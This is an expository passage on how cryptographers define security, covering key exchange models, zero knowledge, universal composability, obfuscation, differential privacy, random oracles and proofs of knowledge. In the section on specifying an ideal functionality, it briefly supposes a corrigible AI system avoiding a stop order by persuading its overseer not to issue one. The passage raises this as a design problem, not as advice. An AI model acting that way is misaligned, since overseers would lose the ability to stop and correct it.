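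In 2023 Signal changed the handshake that starts a conversation, adding a component meant to resist quantum computers. Rune Fiedler and Günther analysed the new handshake in another adapted game, which lets the adversary take almost any combination of long-term, medium-term and single-use keys that doesn't make the attack trivial. Cremers and Zhao, in *Secure Messaging with Strong Compromise Resilience, Temporal Privacy, and Immediate Decryption*, designed a protocol for a similarly detailed range of compromises.

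Other researchers still start from eCK. *HDKEM* (October 2026) combines a classical key, a post-quantum key and a third key from an outside source, such as a quantum link. One of its three changes to eCK lets the adversary query that source. The protocol is also meant to be deniable, so a signature by either party passes the same check. A thief who has Alice's signing key can therefore pose to her as Bob. Ordinary eCK requires a protocol to withstand this attack, but in HDKEM, whether a session without a partner counts as fresh depends on the protocol's mode.

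### Whether the variety is a strength

These cases support the view that different uses need different definitions. A TPM, a web server and a messaging app lose different secrets, and deniability can conflict with protection against a stolen key. A single definition would have to leave out some of these needs or require more than some good protocols can provide.

However, meeting a definition written for one protocol is weaker evidence of security than meeting a definition written independently. People who define security for their own protocol can exclude an awkward attack by calling it a trivial win, and readers have to study the freshness rule to notice. A company that wrote a definition of corrigibility around its own AI model would invite the same suspicion. The analysts of TLS and Signal had some protection against this suspicion because they stated their rules precisely enough for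 others to dispute them.

Much of the variety also has nothing to do with users' needs. Brzuska and colleagues point out that the partnering rule and the way of handling trivial wins don't reflect any intuition about the attacker's strength, yet they can make two models incomparable. The number of Test queries affects how much security is lost when a proof combines the key exchange with encryption. If only one query is allowed, the proof has to replace session keys with random ones one at a time, and each replacement weakens the guarantee. If the key exchange's own proof has a similar loss, the total loss grows with the square of the number of sessions. For a billion sessions (about 2³⁰), a bound of 2⁻⁸⁰ on the adversary's advantage becomes 2⁻²⁰.

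Brzuska and colleagues fix these technical choices and vary only the freshness rule, so that a reader can compare two definitions by what each allows to leak. This seems the right division, because it keeps the differences that matter to users. But their game can't reproduce every earlier model. In eCK, the adversary may test a session before anyone can know whether it will end up fresh, and the game penalises the adversary afterwards if it doesn't. Their game instead withholds the answer to any query that would break the freshness rule. They offer their versions of the older models as approximations, and don't claim that proofs carry over between the originals and these versions.

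## Universal composability and comparison with an ideal protocol

Definitions of key exchange specify what an adversary may do and what it must fail to achieve. Another style of definition describes a perfect version of the task, carried out by an imaginary trusted party called an ideal functionality, and requires that no efficient observer can distinguish the real protocol from the perfect version. For example, an auction protocol meets this kind of definition if running it is indistinguishable from handing sealed bids to an honest auctioneer, so the definition doesn't need to list the ways a bidder might cheat.

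### Zero knowledge and the simulator

This style grew out of work on proofs. A proof usually reveals more than the truth of a statement. For example, proving that a number is a square modulo N by showing its square root also reveals the root. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defined zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true and reveal nothing else that it couldn't have computed alone.

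Suppose a prover wants to show that 23 is a square modulo 77. She knows one square root, 10. Its square, 100, leaves remainder 23 when divided by 77. The prover and verifier repeat the following steps many times.

1. The prover picks a random number r and sends u = r² mod 77. If r = 3, she sends 9.
2. The verifier replies with a random bit.
3. If the bit is 0, the prover sends r, and the verifier checks that its square is u. If the bit is 1, she sends 10r mod 77, here 30, and the verifier checks that its square is 23u. Both 30² = 900 and 23 × 9 = 207 leave remainder 53.

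If 23 were not a square, u and 23u could not both be squares, so a cheating prover could not answer at least one of the two bits. She would pass 100 rounds with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

The definition ensures that the verifier learns nothing more by requiring a simulator for every efficient verifier, including one that breaks the rules. The simulator must produce conversations indistinguishable from real ones without knowing the root. In this protocol, it guesses the verifier's bit before choosing u. If it guesses 1, it picks the final answer first, say 5, and works backwards to u = 58, because 23 × 58 = 1,334 leaves remainder 25. It then runs the verifier on 58 and answers 5 if the verifier sends 1. Otherwise, it resets the verifier and tries again, which takes two attempts per round on average. The verifier could therefore run the simulator itself and learn anything it could learn from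 the prover.

Resetting the verifier, or rewinding it, gives the simulator an advantage that a cheating prover lacks.

Goldwasser and colleagues hoped that a zero-knowledge proof could replace a trusted party anywhere in a larger protocol. They noted that stating this as a general theorem required a general framework for describing protocols.

### Real and ideal worlds

In 1987 Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson applied the idea of a trusted party to multi-party computation, in which several people compute a function of inputs they want to keep secret. *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols* (Canetti, 2000) gives a version of the resulting definition that compares two worlds. In the real world, the parties run the protocol, and an adversary controls some of them. In the ideal world, the parties hand their inputs to a trusted party, which computes the function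 and returns the results. A protocol is secure if every real adversary has a simulator in the ideal world that controls the same parties and, for any inputs, produces an indistinguishable outcome. The outcome consists of the outputs of the adversary or simulator and all the parties, taken together.

In a sealed-bid auction, a corrupt bidder in the ideal world can submit any bid and learn the result, so the definition allows this in the real world too. It doesn't allow a bidder to double a rival's encrypted bid, as in the attack on ElGamal, because the simulator has to submit its bid without seeing the rival's and so couldn't reproduce that outcome.

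Canetti proved that designers can safely combine protocols that meet this definition, as long as no two run at the same time. But some natural protocols that meet it become insecure when an attacker coordinates just two simultaneous copies.

### Zero knowledge under composition

*On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (Goldreich and Krawczyk, 1990) showed that a protocol can meet the original definition of zero knowledge and still leak knowledge when it is run twice, even if the second run starts after the first ends. The counterexample uses a set of strings that look random but that no efficient algorithm can find. The verifier sends the prover a random string. If the string is in the set, the prover reveals a secret that the verifier couldn't compute. Otherwise, the prover sends a random member of the set. In a single run, the verifier has almost no chance of sending a member,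 and the string it receives looks random, so a simulator can imitate the prover by sending a random string. In the next run, however, the verifier can send that member back and get the secret.

By 1989 Goldwasser and colleagues had already changed the definition to give the verifier an extra input, which can hold anything it learned earlier. The simulator receives the same input and must succeed whatever that input contains. The protocol in the counterexample does not meet this definition, because the extra input could be a member of the set. Goldreich and Yair Oren proved that the stronger property still holds when a protocol is run any reasonable number of times in sequence.

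Protocols that are zero-knowledge on their own don't always remain so when run in parallel. Goldreich and Krawczyk used 2ⁿ numbered sets of hard-to-find strings to build two protocols that are each zero-knowledge, even when the verifier has extra input, but lose that property when run in parallel.

- **Protocol A.** The prover picks a random number i. If the verifier replies with a member of set i, the prover reveals the secret.
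- **Protocol B.** The verifier picks a number j, and the prover replies with a random member of set j.

A verifier that runs both protocols at once waits for i in protocol A, sends the same number as j in protocol B, and uses B's reply to answer A and get the secret. This doesn't work if the protocols run one after the other. If B comes first, the verifier has to choose j before it knows i, and if A comes first, it has to answer before B can supply a member of the set. The verifier can't rely on its extra input either, because that input is too short to hold a member of every set.

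These protocols are contrived, and their provers have unlimited computing power. But another of Goldreich and Krawczyk's results applies to the protocol for squares. To save time, the two sides might run 100 rounds at once, so that the prover sends 100 numbers and the verifier replies with 100 bits. The earlier simulator would have to guess all the bits correctly, which takes about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. Goldreich and Krawczyk proved that no efficient simulator that treats the verifier as a black box can succeed, unless squares are easy to recognise. The parallel version may still be safe, but it can't be proved safe in the usual way.

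### Canetti's definition

One response is to include a protocol's surroundings in each definition, as Bellare and Rogaway did when they let the adversary run many key exchange sessions. Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, objected that such definitions keep growing and cover only the surroundings someone thought to include. He wanted a definition under which proving one copy of a protocol secure by itself would guarantee its security whatever else is running.

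He modeled everything outside the protocol, including other protocols and human users, as an algorithm called the environment, Z. Z interacts with one of two worlds.

- **Real world.** The parties run a protocol ρ. An adversary A reads their messages, decides when to deliver them, and can take over parties.
- **Ideal world.** The parties only pass their inputs to an ideal functionality F and report its outputs. A simulator S takes A's place. It sees what F reveals to it and controls any corrupted parties.

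In both worlds, Z chooses the parties' inputs, reads their outputs, and exchanges messages with A or S whenever it likes. At the end, Z outputs a bit as its guess about which world it is in. The protocol ρ securely realises F if for every A there is an S such that for every Z,

|Pr[Z outputs 1 in the real world] − Pr[Z outputs 1 in the ideal world]|

is negligible.

The order of "for every" and "there is" in the definition means that the simulator may depend on the adversary, but the same simulator has to work against every environment Z. Earlier definitions let the outside world supply inputs at the start and collect outputs at the end. In this definition, Z exchanges messages with the simulator throughout, so the simulator can't rewind Z or take back a message that Z has already received. Many older security proofs relied on rewinding and therefore don't work under this definition.

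### The composition theorem

Suppose an auction protocol uses 1,000 copies of an ideal functionality F, and a protocol ρ securely realises F. By the composition theorem, a designer can replace every copy of F with a copy of ρ, and no environment can distinguish the two versions. If the auction was secure with the ideal copies, it is still secure with the real ones, even if they all run at once and alongside unrelated protocols.

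The proof replaces the copies one at a time, much as Goldwasser and Micali's proof changed a message one bit at a time. If some environment could distinguish 1,000 ideal copies from 1,000 real ones with advantage 0.1, at least one replacement would account for 0.0001 or more of that advantage. A new environment can then run the old environment, the auction and the other 999 copies inside itself, leaving only the replaced copy outside. It distinguishes a single copy of ρ from F with advantage at least 0.0001, which contradicts the security of ρ unless an advantage of that size is negligible.

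The auction and the other copies may exchange information with the adversary between any two messages of the copy in question. The new environment must be able to do the same, so the definition lets Z communicate with the adversary at any time.

### An ideal commitment

A commitment protocol is the digital version of a sealed envelope. Alice commits to a value and can't change it later, and Bob learns nothing about it until she opens the envelope. Canetti and Fischlin's *Universally Composable Commitments* defines an ideal functionality for committing to one bit.

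1. When Alice submits a bit b for Bob, the functionality stores b. It tells Bob and the adversary that Alice has committed to something, but not what. It ignores any later attempt to commit.
2. When Alice asks to open the commitment, the functionality sends b to Bob and the adversary, then halts. If it has stored nothing, it just halts.

These instructions also specify what may leak, since the adversary learns who has committed to whom. They rule out copying without an explicit ban, because a rival who hasn't learned Alice's bit can't submit it. Earlier definitions needed a separate non-malleability requirement, and the standard version considered only other copies of the same protocol. Canetti and Fischlin noted that it's easy to find two commitment protocols that each meet this requirement, even though an attacker can turn a commitment made with one into a related commitment made with the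 other.

A real commitment protocol needs a simulator with two abilities. If Alice is corrupt, the simulator must work out her bit from the commitment, because it has to submit a bit to the functionality. If Alice is honest, the simulator must produce a convincing commitment before it receives her bit, one that it can later open as either 0 or 1.

Canetti and Fischlin proved that no protocol between only Alice and Bob can allow this without some shared setup. Their proof goes as follows.

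1. Let the environment secretly pick a random bit b and run the honest program for committing to it. The adversary has taken over Alice and merely passes messages between the environment and Bob.
2. In the ideal world, the simulator has to answer these messages as Bob would and submit a bit to the functionality. If it submits the wrong one, the environment notices when the commitment opens. The simulator must therefore extract b from the conversation.
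3. The simulator can't rewind the environment, so it has no power that a real Bob lacks. A dishonest Bob can run the simulator's program while talking to an honest Alice, and learn her bit before she opens the commitment.
4. In the ideal world, nobody can guess Alice's unopened bit with probability better than one half. The protocol therefore fails the definition when Bob is corrupt.

The theorem covers only protocols that can finish when both sides are honest. A protocol that never sends a message would meet the definition trivially, because the simulator can also withhold the functionality's messages forever. Commitment also becomes possible if other parties help and a majority of them stay honest.

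### A common reference string

Canetti and Fischlin got around the impossibility with a common reference string, which a trusted process chooses in advance and everyone can read. In the ideal world the simulator chooses the string, so it can plant a secret there that gives the simulator an advantage over a real Bob.

One of their protocols adapts an older scheme based on a pseudorandom generator G that stretches n bits to 4n. In the older scheme, the reference string σ is 4n random bits. Alice picks a random seed r and sends G(r) to commit to 0, or G(r) ⊕ σ to commit to 1. To open the commitment, she reveals the bit and r.

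To cheat, Alice would need two seeds for which σ = G(r₀) ⊕ G(r₁). There are only 2²ⁿ pairs of seeds but 2⁴ⁿ possible strings, so such a pair exists with probability at most 2⁻²ⁿ. The simulator picks two seeds first and computes σ from them, and σ still looks random to everyone else. The simulator can then send G(r₀) and open it later as 0 with r₀ or as 1 with r₁. To let the simulator extract bits as well, Canetti and Fischlin used two generators whose outputs the simulator can recognise with secret keys.

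Everyone has to trust whoever makes the string, since that person could plant the same secrets and use them to cheat. This protocol also uses up a fresh part of the string for every bit. Another of their protocols uses IND-CCA2 encryption so that it can reuse a short string. Alice encrypts her name along with the value that opens the commitment, so nobody else can pass off her commitment as their own.

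They then used ideal commitments to build a zero-knowledge proof and showed that this step needs no unproved assumption. Such assumptions are needed only when a real commitment protocol replaces the ideal one. In *Universally Composable Two-Party and Multi-Party Secure Computation*, Canetti, Lindell and colleagues (2002) extended the reference-string approach to essentially any task involving two or more parties.

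Prabhakaran and Sahai (2004), in *New Notions of Security*, avoided the trusted string by changing the definition to give the environment, the adversary and the simulator some computing power beyond polynomial time. Their protocols rely on new hardness assumptions.

### Criticisms and rival frameworks

In 2004, Rogaway called the general frameworks a particularly important advance. He thought definitions and proofs for complicated tasks had become too long to be convincing, and hoped that building protocols from simpler parts would help. But he found the frameworks themselves long, complex and sometimes imprecise.

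The history of Canetti's framework supports that complaint. Canetti first posted the paper in December 2000 and had revised it 15 times by February 2020. He wrote that its spirit and structure had stayed the same but "many important details have changed". A general framework has to specify, for example, which program runs next, how messages reach the right copy of a protocol, and what "polynomial time" means when programs can start other programs. Anyone relying on an old proof may need to check which version of the framework it used.

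Rogaway also questioned the role of the simulator. It captures zero knowledge directly, but he thought it played a more technical role for tasks such as commitment and key distribution. Someone who wants a commitment to work like a sealed envelope is unlikely to ask for a simulator that can extract its contents. The impossibility proof offers a partial answer. Its environment could stand for an honest person whose messages the adversary forwards as its own. The adversary has then committed to a bit it doesn't know, which the ideal functionality forbids. In an auction, a bidder could do this to match a rival's sealed bid. However, non-malleability, a weaker requirement, already deals with many such cases.

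Last, he questioned whether an ideal functionality can express every concern, giving the example of receipt-freeness in voting. A voting protocol is receipt-free if voters can't prove to anyone how they voted, which protects them from bribery and threats. Suppose the ideal functionality collects votes and announces the totals, while in the real protocol each voter encrypts a vote using random bits. A voter who keeps those bits can show them to a buyer as a receipt. Comparing the real and ideal worlds may not reveal this problem, because honest voters never hand over their random bits. Treating a bribed voter as corrupt doesn't solve it, because the simulator then learns that person's real vote and can produce a matching receipt.

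In 2015 Joël Alwen, Rafail Ostrovsky, Hong-Sheng Zhou and Vassilis Zikas gave a universally composable definition that covers receipt-freeness and considers whether coerced people can deceive their coercer. They had to extend the comparison with an ideal protocol, so Rogaway's doubt about the original framework was justified.

Birgit Pfitzmann and Michael Waidner developed a framework similar to Canetti's at about the same time, though Canetti and Fischlin considered its composition theorem much weaker. In 2011 Dennis Hofheinz and Shoup published GNUC, short for "GNUC's Not UC", which stays close to Canetti's framework but treats running time and corruption differently. Ueli Maurer's constructive cryptography treats a protocol as a way of building one resource from others, such as a secure channel from a shared key and an insecure channel. It does not require a particular model of computation.

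Canetti, Ran Cohen and Yehuda Lindell published a simpler variant of the universal composability framework in 2015. It assumes a fixed set of parties and builds in authenticated communication, which suits ordinary multi-party computation. Protocols that are secure in this variant are also secure in the full framework, so designers who use it still have the general composition theorem.

### Specifying the ideal

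All of these frameworks require a complete written ideal functionality before they can be used to judge a protocol. It has to specify what each party may submit and when, what each party receives, and what the adversary learns.

If the ideal is too demanding, no practical protocol can match it. An ideal channel that hid the length of every message would force senders to pad a one-word reply to the length of the largest file they might send, so cryptographers usually let the functionality reveal the length. If the ideal is too permissive, the real protocol may have the same weakness and still count as secure. For example, if two people use a trusted party to compute their average salary, each can work out the other's salary from the result. A protocol that securely realises this functionality also lets each person learn the other's salary.

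An ideal protocol for a corrigible AI system could easily specify that a trusted party carries out the system's actions until an overseer orders it to stop. But the protocol would also have to specify what the system may tell the overseer, because the system could avoid a stop order by persuading the overseer not to give one. Blocking all communication would prevent this, but it would also keep the system from answering questions or reporting problems.

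## Definitions that proved impossible to satisfy

Canetti and Fischlin's theorem about commitments is one of several proofs that no scheme can satisfy a particular definition. Another concerns program obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that people can run it but can't work out what is inside. With a good obfuscator, you could give an assistant a program that pays bills from your bank account, and the assistant couldn't extract your password from it. In 1976, Diffie and Hellman suggested obfuscating a program that encrypts under a secret key, so that anyone could use the result as a public key.

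### Programs that no obfuscator can hide

In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues defined virtual black-box obfuscation, which requires that the obfuscated code reveal nothing that people couldn't learn by running the program. Let O(P) be the obfuscated version of a program P. For every efficient adversary A that reads O(P) and outputs one bit, there must be an efficient simulator S that can only submit inputs to P and see the outputs, such that

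|Pr[A outputs 1 given O(P)] − Pr[S outputs 1 by querying P]|

is negligible.

The same paper proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. The proof uses two programs and two secret random strings, α and β, of 100 bits each.

- **C** returns β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise.
- **D** takes a program as its input, runs it on α for a limited time, and returns 1 if the answer is β and 0 otherwise.

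Someone who holds obfuscated versions of C and D can give the obfuscated C to the obfuscated D as input, and D returns 1. This works however thoroughly the obfuscator scrambles the code, because the obfuscated C must still behave like the original. If C is replaced by a program Z that always returns 0, D returns 0. Anyone with the obfuscated code can therefore tell C from Z. The simulator can't, because it would have to submit α to C, or give D a program that happens to return β on α, and each attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

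Barak and colleagues combined C and D into a single program that no obfuscator can hide, adding an input bit that selects between them. A circuit accepts inputs of a fixed length, and its own obfuscated version is too long, so they let D work through the other circuit one gate at a time, on encrypted bits.

Nobody would write such a program for ordinary use, but the paper also built the trick into encryption and signature schemes. These schemes are secure against an adversary who can only query them, but anyone who has their code in any form can recover the keys. So no obfuscator can turn every secret-key scheme into a public-key one.

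### A weaker goal for obfuscators

The paper proposed indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO, as a fallback. It requires that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient adversary can tell their obfuscated versions apart. For example, (x + y)² − (x − y)² and 4xy always give the same result, so after padding the shorter program, an obfuscator must hide which formula the programmer used. The counterexample doesn't apply to iO because C and Z give different outputs on the input α, so iO doesn't require their obfuscated versions to be indistinguishable.

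Jain, Lin and Sahai explain in *Indistinguishability obfuscation* (2022) why nobody is likely to prove this version (iO) impossible. If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, an obfuscator could efficiently convert all equivalent programs of a given size into one standard form. A proof that iO is impossible would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, settling a famous open question in computer science.

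It was less clear what iO was good for, since its definition isn't stated in terms of secrets. Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum gave a partial answer in 2007. If some equivalent program of the same size hides a secret, then obfuscating the original hides it too, because nobody can distinguish the obfuscated versions of the two programs. The programmer doesn't need to know what that equivalent program looks like.

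In 2013 Amit Sahai and Brent Waters showed how to exploit this. One of their examples does what Diffie and Hellman wanted. It uses a pseudorandom generator G that stretches 100 bits to 200, and a function F whose outputs look random to anyone without its key K. The receiver keeps K and publishes an obfuscated program that takes a message m and a random seed r and returns

(G(r), F_K(G(r)) ⊕ m).

The receiver can use K to recompute F_K(G(r)) and recover m. The security proof changes the game in small steps that the adversary can't notice.

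1. Replace G(r) in the target ciphertext with a truly random 200-bit string t. The adversary can't tell, because G is a pseudorandom generator.
2. G has at most 2¹⁰⁰ outputs, so t is almost certainly not one of them, and the published program never computes F at t. Replace K inside the program with a "punctured" key that works everywhere except at t. The program still behaves the same on every input, so iO hides the change.
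3. To someone with only the punctured key, F_K(t) looks random. It therefore hides m like a one-time pad.

The real key never had to be hidden in the black-box sense. Sahai and Waters used similar arguments to build deniable encryption, which lets a sender plausibly claim to have sent a different message.

### From broken candidates to a proof

These applications needed an obfuscator, and the first mathematical candidate also appeared in 2013. It relied on multilinear maps, a new tool for computing polynomials on hidden numbers. Cycles of attacks and fixes followed, according to Jain and colleagues. Most candidates had no security proof based on a simple assumption. Others had proofs based on assumptions invented for the purpose, many of which turned out to be false. When Aayush Jain gave a talk on the subject in Japan in 2018, a listener said he thought iO didn't exist, according to Quanta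 Magazine's *Computer Scientists Achieve ‘Crown Jewel’ of Cryptography* (2020).

Researchers gradually reduced how much multiplication the hidden numbers had to support. They got down to polynomials of degree 3, but the available maps for degree 3 had the same weaknesses as the earlier ones. Degree 2 was different, because cryptographers had used bilinear maps, which support it, for years. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, completed a construction that needed four assumptions, and presented it at a conference in 2021. Later work reduced the number to three:

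- Linear equations with random errors in a small share of them look like random numbers.
- Some pseudorandom generator stretches its seed substantially even though each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits.
- A certain problem about exponents, which cryptographers have used since 2004, is hard in groups with a bilinear map.

All three had served other purposes before anyone used them for obfuscation, but the proof needs them in a strong form, in which an adversary's advantage shrinks almost exponentially.

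This showed that iO was plausible, but the construction is far too slow to run. Practical obfuscators still have no such proof and a poor record. Jain and colleagues report that participants in a 2021 contest for hiding keys in software broke all 97 entries before it ended. PSE's *Machina iO* (2026), the roadmap of a project to make iO practical, still lists basic components among the year's tasks and puts completion at 10 percent.

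A large quantum computer would also break the 2021 construction, because it relies on bilinear maps. In *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) say the main pressing question in the area is whether a quantum-resistant version exists. The candidates for one use lattice problems, chiefly learning with errors, in which one must recover secret numbers from equations that are each slightly wrong. But their constructions also include public "hints" about the secrets, so their security depends on new assumptions that the hints are harmless. Hsieh, Jain and Lin, in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*, report that attacks have exposed structural weaknesses in these assumptions, and propose another. Branco and colleagues instead try to reduce the whole problem to obfuscating one narrower class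 of functions.

The definition of iO is still changing. A game for iO would let the adversary submit two equivalent programs, but checking equivalence for programs with 100-bit inputs would mean comparing them on 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. Nobody can therefore efficiently confirm that an adversary has won. In *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO*, Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) work with pairs of programs whose equivalence has a proof in a particular logical theory, and with a variant of iO whose violations can be checked efficiently. Their constructions also have a weaker hardness requirement than earlier ones of this kind.

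### What a database reveals

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a definition of privacy that proved too strong to satisfy. It required that access to a statistical database not let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. This is close to semantic security, with the database in place of the ciphertext.

In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of non-malleability, showed that no useful database can meet that standard. Suppose a database gives the average height of women in various countries, and someone already knows that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That person can look up the average and learn Gross's height, even if Gross isn't in the database. Without the database, they could infer little about her height from what they already knew.

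The general proof works the same way. A useful database must give people answers they couldn't predict. The proof uses one such answer as the key of a one-time pad, encrypts a sensitive fact with it, and gives the adversary the ciphertext as outside knowledge. The ciphertext reveals nothing on its own, but an adversary who gets the key from the database can decrypt the fact. Encryption avoids this problem because the adversary isn't supposed to receive any message, whereas the user of a database is both its intended recipient and the potential adversary.

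Dwork's replacement, differential privacy, came out of work with Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith. It limits how much one person's participation can change the answers. A randomised method M for answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for every two databases X and X′ that differ in one person's record and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X′) ∈ S].

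The database can still reveal Gross's height, but it would have done so almost as readily if she had refused to take part.

A survey technique from 1965, randomised response, meets the definition. Each person is asked an embarrassing yes-or-no question and flips a coin in private. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no says it with probability 1/4. These probabilities differ by a factor of 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

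Suppose 300 of 1,000 people have the true answer yes. The expected number of yeses is

300 × 3/4 + 700 × 1/4 = 400.

A researcher who sees 400 yeses subtracts the 250 that would appear if nobody's true answer were yes, then doubles the remaining 150 to get an estimate of 300 true yeses. The estimate will typically be off by about 27 people. The answers reveal much less about any individual. If someone said "yes", the chance that their true answer is yes is 56 percent, up from 30 percent before the survey.

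Unlike the advantage in an encryption game, ε can't be negligible. With 1,000 people and ε = 0.000001, changing every record, one at a time, would change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^0.001, or about 1.001. A database in which everyone said yes would give almost the same answers as one in which everyone said no. Someone therefore has to choose how much privacy to give up for accuracy, and the privacy loss grows with each answer because the ε values add up.

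Differential privacy has been useful in practice, but the choice of ε can leave its formal guarantee weak. The US Census Bureau used a slightly relaxed version for the 2020 census, with ε = 17.14 for its main file on people. That value allows one person's record to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 28 million. This is a worst-case bound, and real attacks may achieve far less, but at this ε the definition gives little reason to expect that.

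A definition of honesty for AI models could be impossible to satisfy for a reason similar to the one that defeated Dalenius's definition of privacy. If it required that a conversation never lead a user to a new false belief, no informative model could meet it, because a true answer can combine with a user's existing mistakes to produce a new one.

### Encryption without coin flips

Deterministic encryption can't meet the definition of semantic security, but it lets a server search an encrypted database or remove duplicate files without decrypting anything, because equal records have equal ciphertexts.

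The weaker definitions protect only messages that are hard to guess. In 2002 Alexander Russell and Hong Wang proposed entropic security, which requires that a ciphertext reveal no useful facts about a message if the adversary is initially very uncertain about it. In 2007 Bellare, Boldyreva and Adam O'Neill adapted the idea to deterministic public-key encryption. Their definition requires that no message have more than a negligible probability and that messages not depend on the public key. Without the second condition, a sender could choose only messages whose ciphertexts begin with 0, or encode a secret in the choice, and the ciphertext would reveal how the message was chosen or what the secret was.

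A random 128-bit key satisfies the first condition, and encrypting such keys is a sensible use of these schemes. Most database columns don't satisfy it, so the schemes aren't secure for them even under the weaker definition. In 2015 Muhammad Naveed, Seny Kamara and Charles Wright tested attacks on hospital records encrypted so that a server could search them. They compared the frequency of each ciphertext with public statistics and recovered attributes such as sex, race and mortality risk for more than 60 percent of patients at more than 60 percent of the hospitals.

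### The dispute over random oracles

Cryptographers kept using the random-oracle model after finding that it could mislead them. The model appealed to designers because they could prove a scheme secure with a random function and then substitute a real hash function, which is a short public program. In 1998 Canetti, Goldreich and Shai Halevi showed that for some schemes this substitution fails with every possible hash function.

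The counterexample starts with a secure signature scheme. Before signing a message m, the modified signer treats m as a program, runs it on itself, and compares the result with H(m). If the two match, the signer reveals its private key. When H is a random function with 256-bit outputs, a match has probability 2⁻²⁵⁶ for each new message, so the scheme is secure in the random oracle model. With a real hash function, an attacker can set m to the function's own code and request a signature. Running m on itself then gives H(m), so the signer reveals the key. Some programs would take the signer too long to run, so the full scheme accepts a short proof of the result instead.

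As with Barak's programs, the attack exploits the difference between having a program's code and only being able to run it. But it doesn't show that any scheme in use is insecure. The three authors disagreed about what this implied, and ended the paper with separate opinions. Goldreich warned against treating a proof in the model as evidence that the real scheme is secure. Halevi found it hard to believe that the model's good record was luck.

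Rogaway, who had popularised the random oracle model with Bellare, objected when a well-known researcher called proofs in it "heuristic arguments". He replied that they are proofs, in a model some people don't find worthwhile. He added that the standard model, which has no random oracles, leaves out the time real computers take, the power they use and the radiation they leak. The random oracle model had led to simpler and faster schemes for many problems, and he and Bellare had claimed only that designing with it was better than designing without definitions and proofs.

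For a long time his side could also argue that the known failures were artificial. That became harder in 2025, when Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a standard kind of protocol for proving that a program ran correctly. So that the prover and verifier don't have to exchange messages, such systems replace the verifier's random challenges with a hash of what the prover has sent so far. In the earlier proof about squares, for instance, the prover would hash her own numbers to get the verifier's bits. The attackers hid a computation of the hash function inside the program whose output they were proving, which let them prove a false output. The attack worked for any hash function, but it required control over how the program was written.

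A more limited goal for hash functions has been useful. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi considered relations R(x, y) that rarely hold when y is random, and required that nobody can find an x for which R(x, H(x)) holds. No public hash function can achieve this for all such relations, since one of them is "y is the result of running x on itself", which holds for y = H(x) when x is H's own code. But many proofs need it only for simpler relations. In 2019 Chris Peikert and Sina Shiehian built a hash function that can replace the random oracle in making zero-knowledge proofs non-interactive, assuming that learning with errors is hard. Most practical designs still use the random-oracle model, because the alternatives are slower or cover fewer schemes.

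### Three responses

Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan teach three responses to an impossibility proof: weaken the definition, weaken the adversary, or find a new class of assumptions. Indistinguishability obfuscation, differential privacy and entropic security all weaken the definition. Each gives up a guarantee people wanted, and it is dangerous to use a scheme as if it still provided that guarantee, as the example of the hospital records shows.

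Public-key encryption became possible only because cryptographers limited the computing power of Shannon's adversary. In multi-party protocols, one can instead limit how many participants conspire. The course gives the example of fewer than a third, and says such limits sometimes allow security even against an adversary with unlimited computing power.

New assumptions can be mathematical, like those behind iO, or physical. A processor that runs a program in a sealed area can provide much of the protection that virtual black-box obfuscation was meant to give. Barak's proof doesn't apply, because users can run the program without holding its code. The guarantee then depends on the manufacturer and the chip, and the course warns about bugs and side channels, such as timing, that can leak what the processor is doing.

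## Extractors and the question of what an AI model knows

Extractors, which OAEP's designers used to define plaintext awareness, came from earlier work on proofs. A machine counts as knowing a secret if an extractor, meaning an efficient algorithm that can run the machine, can get the secret out of it. The definition doesn't depend on where or how the machine stores the secret, so nobody has to look inside the machine for a memory or a belief.

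### Schnorr's protocol

In 1989 Claus Schnorr published a protocol that lets a smart card show that it holds a secret key without revealing it. A small version uses powers of 2 modulo 23, which repeat every 11 steps because 2¹¹ leaves remainder 1. The prover's secret is x = 7, and everyone knows that 2ˣ mod 23 = 13.

1. The prover picks a random exponent r and sends the commitment 2ʳ. If r = 4, it sends 16.
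2. The verifier replies with a random challenge c from 0 to 10, say 3.
3. The prover sends s = r + cx mod 11. Here 4 + 21 = 25, which leaves 3.
4. The verifier checks that 2ˢ equals 2ʳ × 13ᶜ modulo 23. Here 2³ = 8, and 16 × 13³ also leaves 8.

As with the proof about squares, anyone could have made up this conversation by working backwards from the challenge and answer to the commitment, so the conversation by itself reveals nothing about the 7.

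An extractor can do more than hold one conversation. It rewinds the prover to the moment after it sent 16, and this time sends the challenge 5. The prover computes 4 + 35 = 39 and answers 6. The extractor now has two equations modulo 11:

3 = r + 3x and 6 = r + 5x.

Subtracting the first from the second leaves 3 = 2x, so x = 7, because 14 leaves remainder 3.

A real verifier can't rewind a smart card, so it doesn't learn the key this way. (A card that used the same r in two conversations would reveal its key through the same calculation.) The extractor, which exists only in the proof, shows that any machine able to answer two challenges for one commitment, however it was built, contains enough information to compute the key.

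### From an idea to a definition

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff suggested the idea of a proof of knowledge in their work on zero knowledge but did not formally define it. Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published a definition in 1988, and Martin Tompa and Heather Woll published another. In *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, Bellare and Goldreich (1992) argued that both definitions were faulty and kept misleading newcomers.

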